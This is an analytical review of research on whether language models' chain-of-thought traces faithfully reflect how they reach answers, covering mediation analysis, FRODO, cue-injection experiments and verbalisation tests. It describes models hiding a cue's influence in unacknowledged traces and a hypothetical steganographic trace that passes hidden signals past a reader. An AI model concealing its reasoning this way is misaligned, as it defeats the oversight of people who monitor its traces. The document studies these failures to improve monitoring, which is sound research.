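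Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. They combined four measures of faithfulness into one score. CASE beat the strongest alternative on this score by 37% on average, with about the same accuracy. One measure is how often the answer changes when a different question is placed above the same trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, this rate fell from 35.8% to 0.2%.

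Blocking attention produced most of the improvement. On ARC-Easy, it raised the combined score from 0.165 to 0.627 without the special training, while training alone raised it only to 0.217. Part of the gain follows from the design of one measure, which replaces the trace with dots and counts how often the answer changes. With attention blocked, the model then has access to neither the question nor a real trace, so its answer is very likely to change.

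On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the combined score also improved, but the direct effect rose for two of the three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the answer changed with the question in 48.0% of cases, up from 38.2%. When Wang and colleagues varied how much of the question they blocked, the answer changed most often, in 65.0% of cases, under a full block. They attribute this to the model losing information it needs for a true-or-false decision. But if the answers were independent coin flips, they would differ only half the time, so some information about the new question was probably still affecting the answer, presumably through the internal states of the trace.

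### Traces that refer to the question

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues block only part of the question. They leave the answer options visible in multiple-choice tasks, and in true-or-false tasks they leave enough of the question visible to include the statement that the model has to judge. Otherwise, a model could reason correctly and still not know which letter to choose.

The timetable example has the same feature. Trace c0 concludes that the train arrives at 16:15, but the answer is C only because the question lists 16:15 third. If the experimenter swaps options B and C and pastes in the same trace, a competent model will answer B. Changing the question has changed the answer while the trace stayed fixed, so the model fails the chain definition even though it answered correctly.

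A trace can depend on the question even more heavily. Suppose the model writes, "Add the journey time to the departure time given above and choose the matching option." Anyone who has the question can follow this. If the departure time changes from 14:40 to 14:35, the same trace should lead to 16:10. Requiring the model to copy every number and option into its trace would restore the chain from question to trace to answer, but would hardly make the reasoning easier to understand.

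One could instead forbid only some direct effects. For example, the answer may depend directly on the options and on numbers that the trace refers to, but not on the colleague's remark. This fits the purpose better, but someone has to decide which parts of the question the model may use directly when it answers. Faithfulness then depends on that decision, as it already did in the experiments by Bao and colleagues, who changed the wording and cues but not the problems themselves.

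### Whether a chain is necessary or sufficient

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a more general objection in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. He argues that a chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the everyday sense, which means that the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

The argument against necessity is that a model may work out the answer internally before it writes anything, then write an accurate record of that reasoning. If the same internal reasoning also determines the answer without going through the text, there is a direct path, but the trace is faithful in the everyday sense. For example, a model might add 95 minutes to 14:40 before writing, then write c0 as a correct account of how it did so. If an experimenter replaces c0 with the rounding trace c1, the model still answers C because it already has the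 result.

He points out that a chain is not sufficient for faithfulness, because it requires the answer to depend on the text of the trace but not on what the text means to a human reader. A trace could contain a hidden message (steganography). Suppose a model always writes "about" in its trace when the colleague favours B, and answers B whenever the word appears. The answer then depends on the trace alone, so the chain holds, but a reader will think the model made a rounding error. He expects models to do this only if something in their training rewards it.

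He also doubts that a chain is desirable. In his thought experiment, a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish a sentence about the language of Paris. If you say "French", you contradict your supposed reasoning and count as unfaithful. To count as faithful, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false. A model that corrects an error planted in its reasoning would likewise count as unfaithful.

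I think the best reply is to give up the chain as a definition of everyday faithfulness and keep it as a safeguard.

Experiments on the trace alone cannot confirm that a model's internal calculation matches the written one, and nostalgebraist stresses that nobody knows how models actually reach their conclusions. A direct path from question to answer may agree with the trace in one case, but in another it may let a colleague's remark in the question affect the answer without going through the trace. If there is no direct path, nothing in the question can change the answer without first changing the trace. Hidden messages remain possible, but they have to be in the trace, and rewording it while keeping its meaning may destroy them.

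The objection to necessity is also strongest when the question is easy. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 96.2% of six-digit additions right without a trace, and Bao and colleagues found that its traces hardly affected its answers on that task. On GSM8K, it got 30.0% right without a trace and 74.8% with one, and corrupting the trace sharply lowered its accuracy. GPT-4 fits this pattern less well. A trace raised its GSM8K accuracy from 49.6% to 94.6%, yet it did not need the correct numbers in that trace.

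## Faithfulness measured by changing the whole question

Unlike Bao and colleagues, who left the problems unchanged, Paul and colleagues replaced each question with one that has a different answer. They say they were the first to use mediation analysis to study whether language models reason faithfully. Their paper came out in November 2024, and its newest models date from that year, so its results are for systems that developers have since replaced.

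Paul and colleagues define faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer, so they measure effects as changes in accuracy.

### The Poseidon example

StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that usually take more than one fact to answer. One of them, x0, is "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" GPT-4 produced x1 by replacing Vulcan with Neptune, which changes the answer from no to yes. In trace c0, Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan the Roman god of fire and metalworking, so they represent different elements. In trace c1, Neptune is the Roman god of the sea and plays much the same role as Poseidon.

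The experimenter can paste the trace about Neptune under the question about Vulcan. If the model switches to "yes", the trace has changed its answer. Pasting the trace about Vulcan under the question about Neptune tests the direct route.

Paul and colleagues measured faithfulness this way using 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 from Causal Understanding, a set of two-option questions about causes. For StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, GPT-4 wrote alternative questions with the opposite answer, and the researchers removed invalid or poor ones by hand. For GSM8K, a program replaced the numbers in each problem. The researchers generated the traces by prompting a model with a description of the task and "Let's think step by step".

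With Acc for the share of right answers, the two effects are

IE = Acc(Y(x0, c0)) − Acc(Y(x0, c1))

DE = Acc(Y(x0, c0)) − Acc(Y(x1, c0)).

These are the natural indirect and direct effects with their signs reversed, so a positive number is a loss of accuracy.

### Results for ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their own traces. The two middle columns of the table below equal the ordinary accuracy minus each effect. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

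| Model and task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with x0 and c1 | Accuracy with x1 and c0 | NIE | NDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 69.2 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 93.5 | 53.5 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 70.1 | 13.8 | 69.1 | 56.3 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 81.1 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| ChatGPT, Causal Understanding | 58.8 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
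| GPT-4, Causal Understanding | 72.5 | 43.4 | 24.5 | 29.1 | 48 |

The formulas do not specify whether the answer to x0 or to x1 counts as correct when the question is x1. If it is the answer to x1, ChatGPT solved 69.1% of the new GSM8K problems despite a trace with the old numbers, which is hard to reconcile with its 13.8% when the question had the right numbers and the trace had the wrong ones. If it is the answer to x0, both figures make sense, because ChatGPT mostly gave the result in the trace. Paul and colleagues must also have scored against x0, since they take a high direct effect to mean that a model relies more on the question than on the trace.

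On GSM8K, ChatGPT depended almost entirely on its trace, while GPT-4 still got 60.1% of the original problems right with the wrong trace. GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect on the other two tasks, so between these two models, Paul and colleagues' claim that the indirect effect gets worse as models become more capable is true only in mathematics.

They also state that GPT-4 changes its answer only 30% of the time when given an altered trace. This figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, which are net losses of accuracy. A count of changed answers would be at least as high, because it would also include changes from wrong to right and from one wrong number to another.

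They report no total effect, which would need the accuracy for x1 with its own trace, scored against the answer to x0. We can estimate a rough value for GPT-4 on StrategyQA by assuming that it answers the new questions as accurately as the old ones. It would then give the old answer in 6.5% of ordinary runs of x1, and the total effect would be 87 points. The effect of the trace would be 40 points, or 46% of the total, starting from x0, but about 65 points, or 74%, starting from x1. Someone who reads only the published 40.0 might conclude that GPT-4 made little use of its reasoning.

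### Wrong answers that don't come from the new trace

With the new trace, GPT-4's accuracy on StrategyQA fell to 53.5%. A fall in accuracy can't distinguish a model that follows the trace from one that is confused by it. GPT-4 might have followed the new trace in nearly half the cases and ignored it in the rest, but a model that was confused by the combination of question and trace and guessed at random would score about 50%.

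Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, show the difference in another setting. They asked a small Gemma-2 model to pick the illogical one of two statements, and altered the input in two ways. When they added random noise, the model gave both options about the same probability. When they replaced a few words so that the other option became correct, the probability moved to that option. Both changes lower accuracy on the original answer, but only the replacement shows the model responding to content.

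This would be easy to check in GSM8K, because a model that follows c1 should give the exact number c1 reaches. Any other wrong number suggests confusion or a mistake. On yes-or-no questions, an experimenter could add a third option such as "the reasoning doesn't match the question", or compare c1 with an irrelevant trace of the same length.

The quality of the traces also limits how large the effect can be. Human judges found 94% of GPT-4's traces correct on StrategyQA, 82% on GSM8K and 65% on Causal Understanding. If a model always gave the trace's conclusion, flawed traces always reached the wrong conclusion, and the new traces were as good as the old ones, its accuracy on StrategyQA would fall from 94% to 6%, a loss of 88 points. On Causal Understanding it would fall from 65% to 35%, a loss of 30. By this rough standard, GPT-4's effect of 29.1 on Causal Understanding is about the maximum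 the traces allow, while its 40.0 on StrategyQA is less than half of the maximum.

Some of the replacement traces don't support a different answer. Besides traces for a changed question, Paul and colleagues show examples where GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA-3-70B received a "counterfactual" trace for the same question. One question is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The answer is yes, because the bird can cover 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km. According to the replacement trace, the albatross couldn't manage it *if* the distance were more than 15,000 km. That is true but irrelevant to a flight of 7,670 km. LLaMA-3-70B still answered yes, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched to no. Paul and colleagues mark LLaMA-3-70B's answer as a failure and the other two as successes.

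### Corrections after the pasted trace

When GPT-4 received altered reasoning in GSM8K, it often judged the steps to be incorrect and went on to write correct ones. Paul and colleagues give this as the reason for its low indirect effect. (Whether correcting a wrong trace should count as a fault is a separate matter.)

It also means that the experiment didn't hold the trace fixed. In splicing as defined earlier, the experimenter closes the reasoning before the model answers. Here GPT-4 added its own new steps after c1, in response to x0, before answering. The question could affect the answer through these new steps, which a reader can see. The indirect effect of c1 could therefore be low even if the answer depended entirely on written reasoning.

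*Breaking the Chain* found that models depend less on the intermediate text when they can solve a task directly, which is another reason to expect low scores from a strong model. On a fact-checking task, where the models scored 0.82 on average without any intermediate text, they often seemed to infer the verdict from the claim and the evidence. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could also solve many GSM8K problems directly.

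### Many changes at once

Replacing the question changes everything in it that matters to the answer, so a large direct effect shows that something in the question affected the answer without going through the trace, but not what it was. That influence may well be harmless. For example, if the question contains "Neptune" but the trace contains "Vulcan", it is reasonable for the model to go back to the question, and its answer then counts towards the direct effect.

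The model can also detect the mismatch. If the departure time in the timetable question is changed from 14:40 to 14:30, the new trace adds 95 minutes to 14:30 and arrives at 16:05, option A. When this trace is pasted under the original question, it plainly contradicts the departure time given there. If the model answers C, it may have rejected the trace because of this contradiction. Its answer is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat an ordinary trace, such as the one that rounds to 16:10, where the departure time is right and the error is in the arithmetic.

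*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) avoids much of this by using a narrower treatment. It measures the same direct and indirect effects for an added hint, so the two versions of a question differ only in that hint. The result therefore concerns the hint and doesn't show how the model handles the rest of the problem. Replacing the whole question is a better way to test whether the written reasoning matters at all.

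### Traces written by GPT-4

Most of the smaller models could not write usable reasoning without help, so Paul and colleagues gave them traces written by GPT-4. They call the effects measured this way controlled direct and indirect effects. Each cell below lists the indirect effect, then the direct effect, in percentage points.

| Model | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causal Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
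| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 / 25 | 27.5 / 8.5 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, examples in prompt | 24.9 / 10 | 45.6 / 0.9 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 / 17.9 | 25.1 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21 / 11 | 47.4 / 2.9 | 5.1 / 4.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 | −2.3 / 8.6 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | 3.5 / 2.5 | 45.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 | 4.6 / 10.8 |
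| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 31.6 / 31.9 | 35.5 / 4.7 | 7.4 / 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 26.1 / 27.3 | 62.6 / 14.7 | 8.5 / 10.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 / 35.7 | 31.23 / 12.2 | 7.4 / 13.1 |
| Flan-Alpaca-11B | 31.2 / 47.9 | 25 / 7.9 | 3.4 / 9.2 |

Pearl's scheme has no controlled indirect effect, and "controlled" here only means that GPT-4 wrote the traces. The direct effect is a valid controlled direct effect for each question, but the indirect effect compares two prescribed traces. It measures whether the tested model responds to the text, but GPT-4 carried out the step from question to trace. So it is the indirect effect of a two-model system, in which GPT-4 reasons and a smaller model answers.

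ChatGPT's results in the two experiments depend heavily on which model wrote the trace. Its indirect effect falls from 15.3 with its own traces to 2.6 with GPT-4's on StrategyQA, and from 21.1 to 4.6 on Causal Understanding. On GSM8K the indirect effect hardly changes, but the direct effect rises from 1.01 to 16.6. LLaMA-2-70B's indirect effect on StrategyQA instead doubles with GPT-4's traces, from 12.1 to 24.1. Paul and colleagues found that models of this size did not write coherent steps without examples, so GPT-4's traces probably gave it more coherent reasoning to use.

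The differences between tasks are the most solid result. The indirect effect is clearly larger on GSM8K than on StrategyQA for every model except LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the two Flan models, and three models with only small gaps (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct). The effects on Causal Understanding are too small to rank the models. A difference of 2.3 points on 175 questions is a net change of four answers, and Paul and colleagues note that the smaller models were close to guessing on this task.

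Their conclusion about training is weaker. They write that models trained on human preferences depend more on the question than on the trace, and suggest that such training discourages faithful reasoning. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fits this pattern on all three tasks. ChatGPT fits it on two, but on GSM8K its indirect effect is more than three times its direct effect. Stable Vicuna, also trained on human preferences, has a larger indirect effect than direct effect on all three tasks. Flan-Alpaca, which was trained on instructions and worked reasoning, has a higher direct effect on StrategyQA than any of these three models.

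Yeo and colleagues found the reverse with a different measure. They identified which of a model's internal states affect its answer and which affect its explanation, then scored how similar the two patterns are. On a set of commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 18 before instruction tuning and 39 after. However, their models explained answers they had already given, so the explanations couldn't have caused those answers.

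### Extensions to reasoning models

Developers now train many models specifically to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4's habit of correcting pasted text is very common in at least one of them. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They left the question alone and changed a digit in one step of the trace, for example from 511 to 611. Then they let the model continue, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand:

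- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 13.3%, it gave the right answer without acknowledging the error.
- In 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step that turned the error into part of a correct calculation.
- In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

An accuracy score counts the first three groups together, as the roughly 97% of cases in which the altered trace had no effect. They differ for a reader, who can see where the answer came from if the model openly corrects the error, but not if it gives the right answer without explanation. Kang and colleagues add that even an open correction might be a rationalisation, if the model noticed the error only because it already had the answer.

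They then tested whether editing the trace changes how much the model relies on it. A model's attention normally adjusts to the text. For one step of the sum, the model's next number agreed with the edited digit in 21.1% of cases. This rose to 73.3% when the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs. Patterns from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so freezing the attention does not by itself explain the rise.

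The model apparently relies less on a step once it contains an error. This suggests that tests with pasted traces underestimate how much a model relies on traces it writes itself, at least in easy arithmetic. The 73.3% isn't the true level of reliance either, because freezing the attention prevents the model from checking its work as it normally might. But if a wrong digit can reduce the model's reliance on a step, a trace about a different god or a different set of numbers may well reduce it more.

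Training may affect mediation more than model size does. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which estimates mediation from a model's internal activations, reports much more mediation in Phi-4-mini-reasoning than in Phi-4, although Phi-4 is nearly four times as large. This result does not fit well with a general decline in mediation as models grow.

### FRODO: training a model to follow a trace

Paul and colleagues also propose a training method, FRODO, which splits the work between two small models. The inference module generates a trace from the question, and the reasoning module produces the answer from the question and the trace.

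The training data for the inference module contain a correct trace for each question, along with counterfactual traces that lead to a different answer and irrelevant traces. The module is then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more likely, relative to the other, than it was before training.

Write c and y for the correct trace and answer, and c′ and y′ for the counterfactual ones. The reasoning module minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

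- language model loss: −log P(y | x, c)
- counterfactual loss: −log P(y′ | x, c′)
- margin loss: max(0, t × IE + m), where IE = log P(x, c, y) − log P(x, c′, y)

The language model loss trains the model to give the right answer after a correct trace. The counterfactual loss, which CASE also uses, trains it to give the wrong answer after a counterfactual trace. The margin loss is meant to make the right answer much more likely after the correct trace than after the counterfactual one. Here m is the required gap, and t labels which of the two is better. As printed, with t = 1, minimising the margin loss would push IE down to −m, the reverse of the stated aim. The usual form of this loss, max(0, m − IE), pushes IE up to at least m, so either t is −1 or the formula contains a misprint.

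With modules of 770 million parameters, FRODO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on traces and answers:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces and answers | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| FRODO without preference training | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| FRODO without counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
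| FRODO without margin loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 |

The average gain in this table is 5.0 points, although the paper's text gives 4.1. Removing the counterfactual loss causes the largest drop, 3.1 points on average. FRODO also did better on questions from a dataset it hadn't trained on, by 1.8 points after training on OpenBookQA and by 3.0 after training on QASC.

To measure reliance on the trace, Paul and colleagues gave 3-billion-parameter models counterfactual traces written by GPT-4. Models with ordinary fine-tuning lost 32.2 points of accuracy on StrategyQA and 29.2 on QuaRel, while models trained with FRODO lost 39.9 and 31.2. When FRODO was used without its counterfactual training loss, the drops were 34.6 and 28.7 points, so on QuaRel the rest of the method did not increase reliance on the trace compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

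### What the reasoning module learns

The counterfactual loss rewards a model for giving a wrong answer. One of the paper's questions is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In the counterfactual trace, the party is registered there and people living in England can vote, so a model trained with this loss should answer yes. The model learns to follow the trace even when it has the knowledge to reject it. This can still raise accuracy, as it did here, if the inference module's traces are usually better than what the reasoning module would work out alone.

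The test of reliance is close to the training task. In both, the model gets a trace that supports the wrong answer and scores well by giving that answer. The improvement shows that the training generalized to traces by a different writer, but it doesn't show that the model reasons from the steps. Paul and colleagues noticed that the reference traces in multiple-choice tasks often contain the answer, and that the model trained with standard fine-tuning learned to copy it. FRODO's reasoning module could do the same. Removing the conclusion from each trace while keeping the steps would test this.

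FRODO does not train the inference module to mention cues that shaped its trace, so the reasoning module may faithfully follow a trace that leaves out the colleague's remark.

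## Faithfulness measured by adding one cue

Researchers study how traces handle a cue, such as a colleague's remark, by adding it to a question and leaving the rest unchanged. This avoids the mismatched names and numbers that arise when the whole question changes. Researchers disagree about whether a trace is faithful if it passes on the effect of the remark without mentioning the colleague.

### The verbalisation test

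The simplest test of this kind, which involves no splicing, is to ask each question with and without the cue, keep the cases where the model switches to the cued answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges the cue. If it doesn't, the trace counts as unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right option in the prompt always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the traces never mentioned the ordering. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), their test used six kinds of hint on exam questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

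The test can't distinguish direct from indirect effects. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same, which is a direct effect. But a trace that carries the cue's influence to the answer, which is an indirect effect, also fails the test if it doesn't mention the cue.

### Splicing traces that don't mention the cue

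*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), uses splicing to separate these cases. They tested three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. They then repeated part of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and on Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model. There were three cues:

- professor: a line before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B"
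- metadata: XML markup in the prompt that gives an answer
- black squares: four solved examples with black squares marking the right option, followed by the question with squares marking the suggested option

The cue pointed to a random option other than the one the model had chosen without the cue. It could therefore point to the right answer when the model's original choice was wrong.

They first repeated the verbalisation test, using another language model to judge the traces. The table covers the 500 OpenbookQA questions. Each cell gives the number of switches to the cued answer and, in brackets, the share the judge counted as unacknowledged.

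| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 292 (80%) | 488 (99%) | 27 (100%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 (100%) | 36 (100%) | 39 (100%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 179 (98%) | 368 (100%) | 45 (100%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 (69%) | 488 (97%) | 6 (100%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 (65%) | 156 (94%) | 65 (100%) |

Some of these percentages are less informative than they appear. Only 16 of Llama-3-8B's 368 unacknowledged switches under the metadata cue came with a usable trace. Most of the other traces were empty or only repeated an end marker, so they could not have mentioned the cue. Under the professor cue, all of Qwen-3-32B's OpenbookQA traces contained words related to the cue, yet the judge counted 55 of 84 switches as unacknowledged. The judge's instructions require the trace to present the cue as a reason for the answer, so mentioning it is not enough.

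A looser criterion gives very different rates. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, counted any reference to the cue and included runs in which the model didn't switch its answer. Two open reasoning models referred to the cue in 81 to 98% of their traces.

For the mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava used only traces without any cue-related words. They calculated the NDE and NIE with p_h(x, c), the probability of the cued option, as the outcome. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each version of a question had exactly one trace. Excluding a trace that mentions the cue therefore excludes the whole question, and the averages cover only questions on which the model didn't mention the cue.

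### Differences between cues and models

Under the professor cue, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero in all nine combinations of small model and dataset. A trace that didn't mention a professor still changed the answer when pasted under a question that didn't mention one either.

The direct effect was often about as large as the indirect effect. For Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was significantly larger on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The Llama comparison probably rests on few questions, because only 16 of the model's 150 unacknowledged switches on StrategyQA and 24 of 175 on OpenbookQA had a usable trace.

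The other two cues gave a clearer pattern. The direct effect was generally larger under the metadata cue, and the indirect effect under the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer, so the model needs the trace only to justify it, while the squares are subtler and influence the answer through the reasoning. This is plausible, but the cues also differ greatly in strength. On ARC-Easy, the metadata changed Gemma-3-4B's answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, and the squares changed it on only 69.

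Zaman and Srivastava also measured the combined probability of all the other options, and concluded that traces can work by suppressing alternatives as well as by promoting the cued answer. These two effects can differ only because a language model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't options. If the options' probabilities summed to one, any rise in the cued answer's probability would equal the fall in the combined probability of the others.

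### Negative indirect effects in Qwen-3-32B

Llama-3.3-70B had non-zero indirect effects on both datasets it was tested on, as did Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA under the professor cue. Under the metadata cue, Qwen's indirect effect was negative on both datasets, meaning that when each trace was paired with the clean question, the trace written with the cue made the cued answer less likely than the trace written without it. Yet the same cue switched Qwen's answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions.

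The size of this negative indirect effect cannot exceed the starting value, p_h(x0, c0). That value is at most 0.5 because the cue never points to the model's original answer, which is its most probable option. It is usually far lower after a trace that supports a different answer.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the traces of reasoning models may suppress an implicit cue. If so, the trace supports the original answer, while the cue works against that answer directly rather than through the trace. A reader could then notice that the final answer doesn't follow from the trace.

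Alternatively, the trace may support the cued answer only while the cue is present. A sentence such as "this agrees with the value supplied" supports B if the prompt supplies B, but means nothing under the clean question. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by holding the prompt at x1 and comparing Y(x1, c1) with Y(x1, c0). A trace that suppresses the cue should lower the probability of B under x1 too, while a trace that relies on the cue should raise it.

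### Traces that already state the answer

The paper prints four pairs of traces, written with and without a cue. One pair is about whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without the cue, the model writes that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answers no. With the professor cue, it writes that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin, and answers yes.

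All four cued traces end by stating the cued answer, with lines such as "So, the answer is: A) Yes." The paper doesn't describe removing this line before splicing. As with FRODO, the model could copy the stated conclusion.

Suppose that, in the timetable example, both traces end with their conclusions, "the answer is C" in c0 and "the answer is B" in c1. With invented numbers, the probability of B might be as follows:

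| | c0, conclusion kept | c1, conclusion kept | c0, conclusion removed | c1, conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question x0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Question x1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The NIE is 0.93 and the NDE is 0.03 when the conclusions are kept, but removing them changes the NIE to 0.05 and the NDE to 0.60. The conclusions inflate the indirect effect, and they hide the direct effect because c0 ends with the answer C, which leads the model to answer C. In this example, the model picks B because of the cue and then writes a justification that has almost no effect on its answer, yet the usual calculation would show nearly complete mediation.

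That report would be correct in a narrow sense, because the last line is part of the trace and the cue's effect does pass through it. But Zaman and Srivastava take a non-zero NIE to rule out after-the-fact justification, and an NIE measured this way can't do that.

Copying can't explain all of their results, though. If models just repeated the conclusion stated in the clean trace, adding the cue would rarely change their answers, and direct effects would be close to zero. Direct effects under the metadata cue were large, so models often gave a different answer from the one in the trace.

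Cutting the trace before its conclusion is a better test. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 MMLU problems on which a professor cue raised the rate of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the cue. They cut the trace after each sentence and placed the part before the cut under the question, with the cue removed. From each cut, the model, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, finished the reasoning and answered 100 times.

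The cued answer usually became gradually more common as the pasted part grew longer, with no jump at any one sentence, so much of the cue's influence came before the conclusion. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the cue slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which such models often use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often across their traces when the cue was present.

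Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the procedure with the same model on medical questions, using 20 traces for each of two kinds of cue. The cued answer reached a probability of 0.5 about 35% of the way through the median trace when the cue was a fabricated clinical claim, and 72% of the way through when the cue merely asserted an answer.

Both studies selected traces that ended at the cued answer, which makes their results harder to interpret. Pasting in more of any trace that ends at B, even one written without a cue, will tend to make B more likely. The cue contributes by making the model write such traces more often, and the weight p(c | x1) − p(c | x0) in the mediation formula measures that increase. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that, without a matched set of clean traces, they can't distinguish the late rise from a model's usual tendency to settle on an answer late.

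### Repeated sampling and the judge model

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models acknowledge a cue if they get more attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and kept the n traces that led to the cued answer. If m of these acknowledge the cue, the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from the n does so is

faithful@k = 1 − binom(n − m, k) / binom(n, k),

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

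Under the professor cue, this measure reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It rose slowly under the metadata cue and barely under the black squares. There were exceptions such as Qwen-3-32B, for which it rose under all three cues. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the model can acknowledge the cue but sometimes leaves it out. They argue that a steady rise is consistent with this explanation but not with traces being faithful only at random.

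The argument doesn't work, because random acknowledgement produces the same curves. If each trace independently acknowledges the cue with probability q, then faithful@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which always rises with k. At k = 16, a rate of 13% per trace gives about 0.89, and a rate of 0.2% gives 0.03, so different rates for different cues are enough to make one curve steep and another flat. The measure is more useful as a guide to monitoring, since it shows how often someone who samples 16 traces would find the cue acknowledged in at least one of them. For someone with only one trace, the relevant value is faithful@1.

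The judge is also unreliable. On 100 traces that Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand, it had an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These rates imply that the human labels marked 16 traces as acknowledging the cue and the judge marked 14, with only 5 in common. Labelling every trace as unacknowledged would have given an accuracy of 84%. GPT-4o did better, with an accuracy of 87% and a precision of 80%, but still missed 12 of the 16.

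False positives are a major concern for faithful@k, although Zaman and Srivastava consider them minor because they mainly study traces labelled unfaithful. The judge wrongly credited about 11% of the traces that didn't acknowledge the cue. If it made this error independently on each trace, a model that never acknowledged the cue would still score about 0.84 on faithful@16. The flat curves for black squares show that the error can't be equally common for all cues, but it may be common for the professor cue, since a trace can mention the professor without relying on him. The mediation results don't depend on the judge because they use a word search.

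### Incompleteness or concealment

Zaman and Srivastava's main argument, which doesn't depend on faithful@k, is that a model's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in sentences must leave things out. A trace that omits the cue may still accurately report the part of the reasoning it covers. They also found that many of the traces that fail the verbalisation test pass two others, one that replaces the trace with dots and another that makes the model unlearn single steps. They claim only that failing to mention the cue doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

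Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They don't require a trace to match the internal computation one to one, and they allow that an incomplete trace can give enough insight for a particular task. They also value traces that affect the answer, because the steps shown contributed to it. But they hold that such a trace "is not necessarily faithful", since it may leave out something else that mattered.

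Their own example shows why. A model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model works through the problem correctly until the last step, where it copies 32 instead of writing 30, and it doesn't mention the false line. If an experimenter pasted this reasoning trace under the question without the false line, the model might well answer 32 again. The trace would then carry the whole effect of the false line while making the error look like an ordinary slip in addition.

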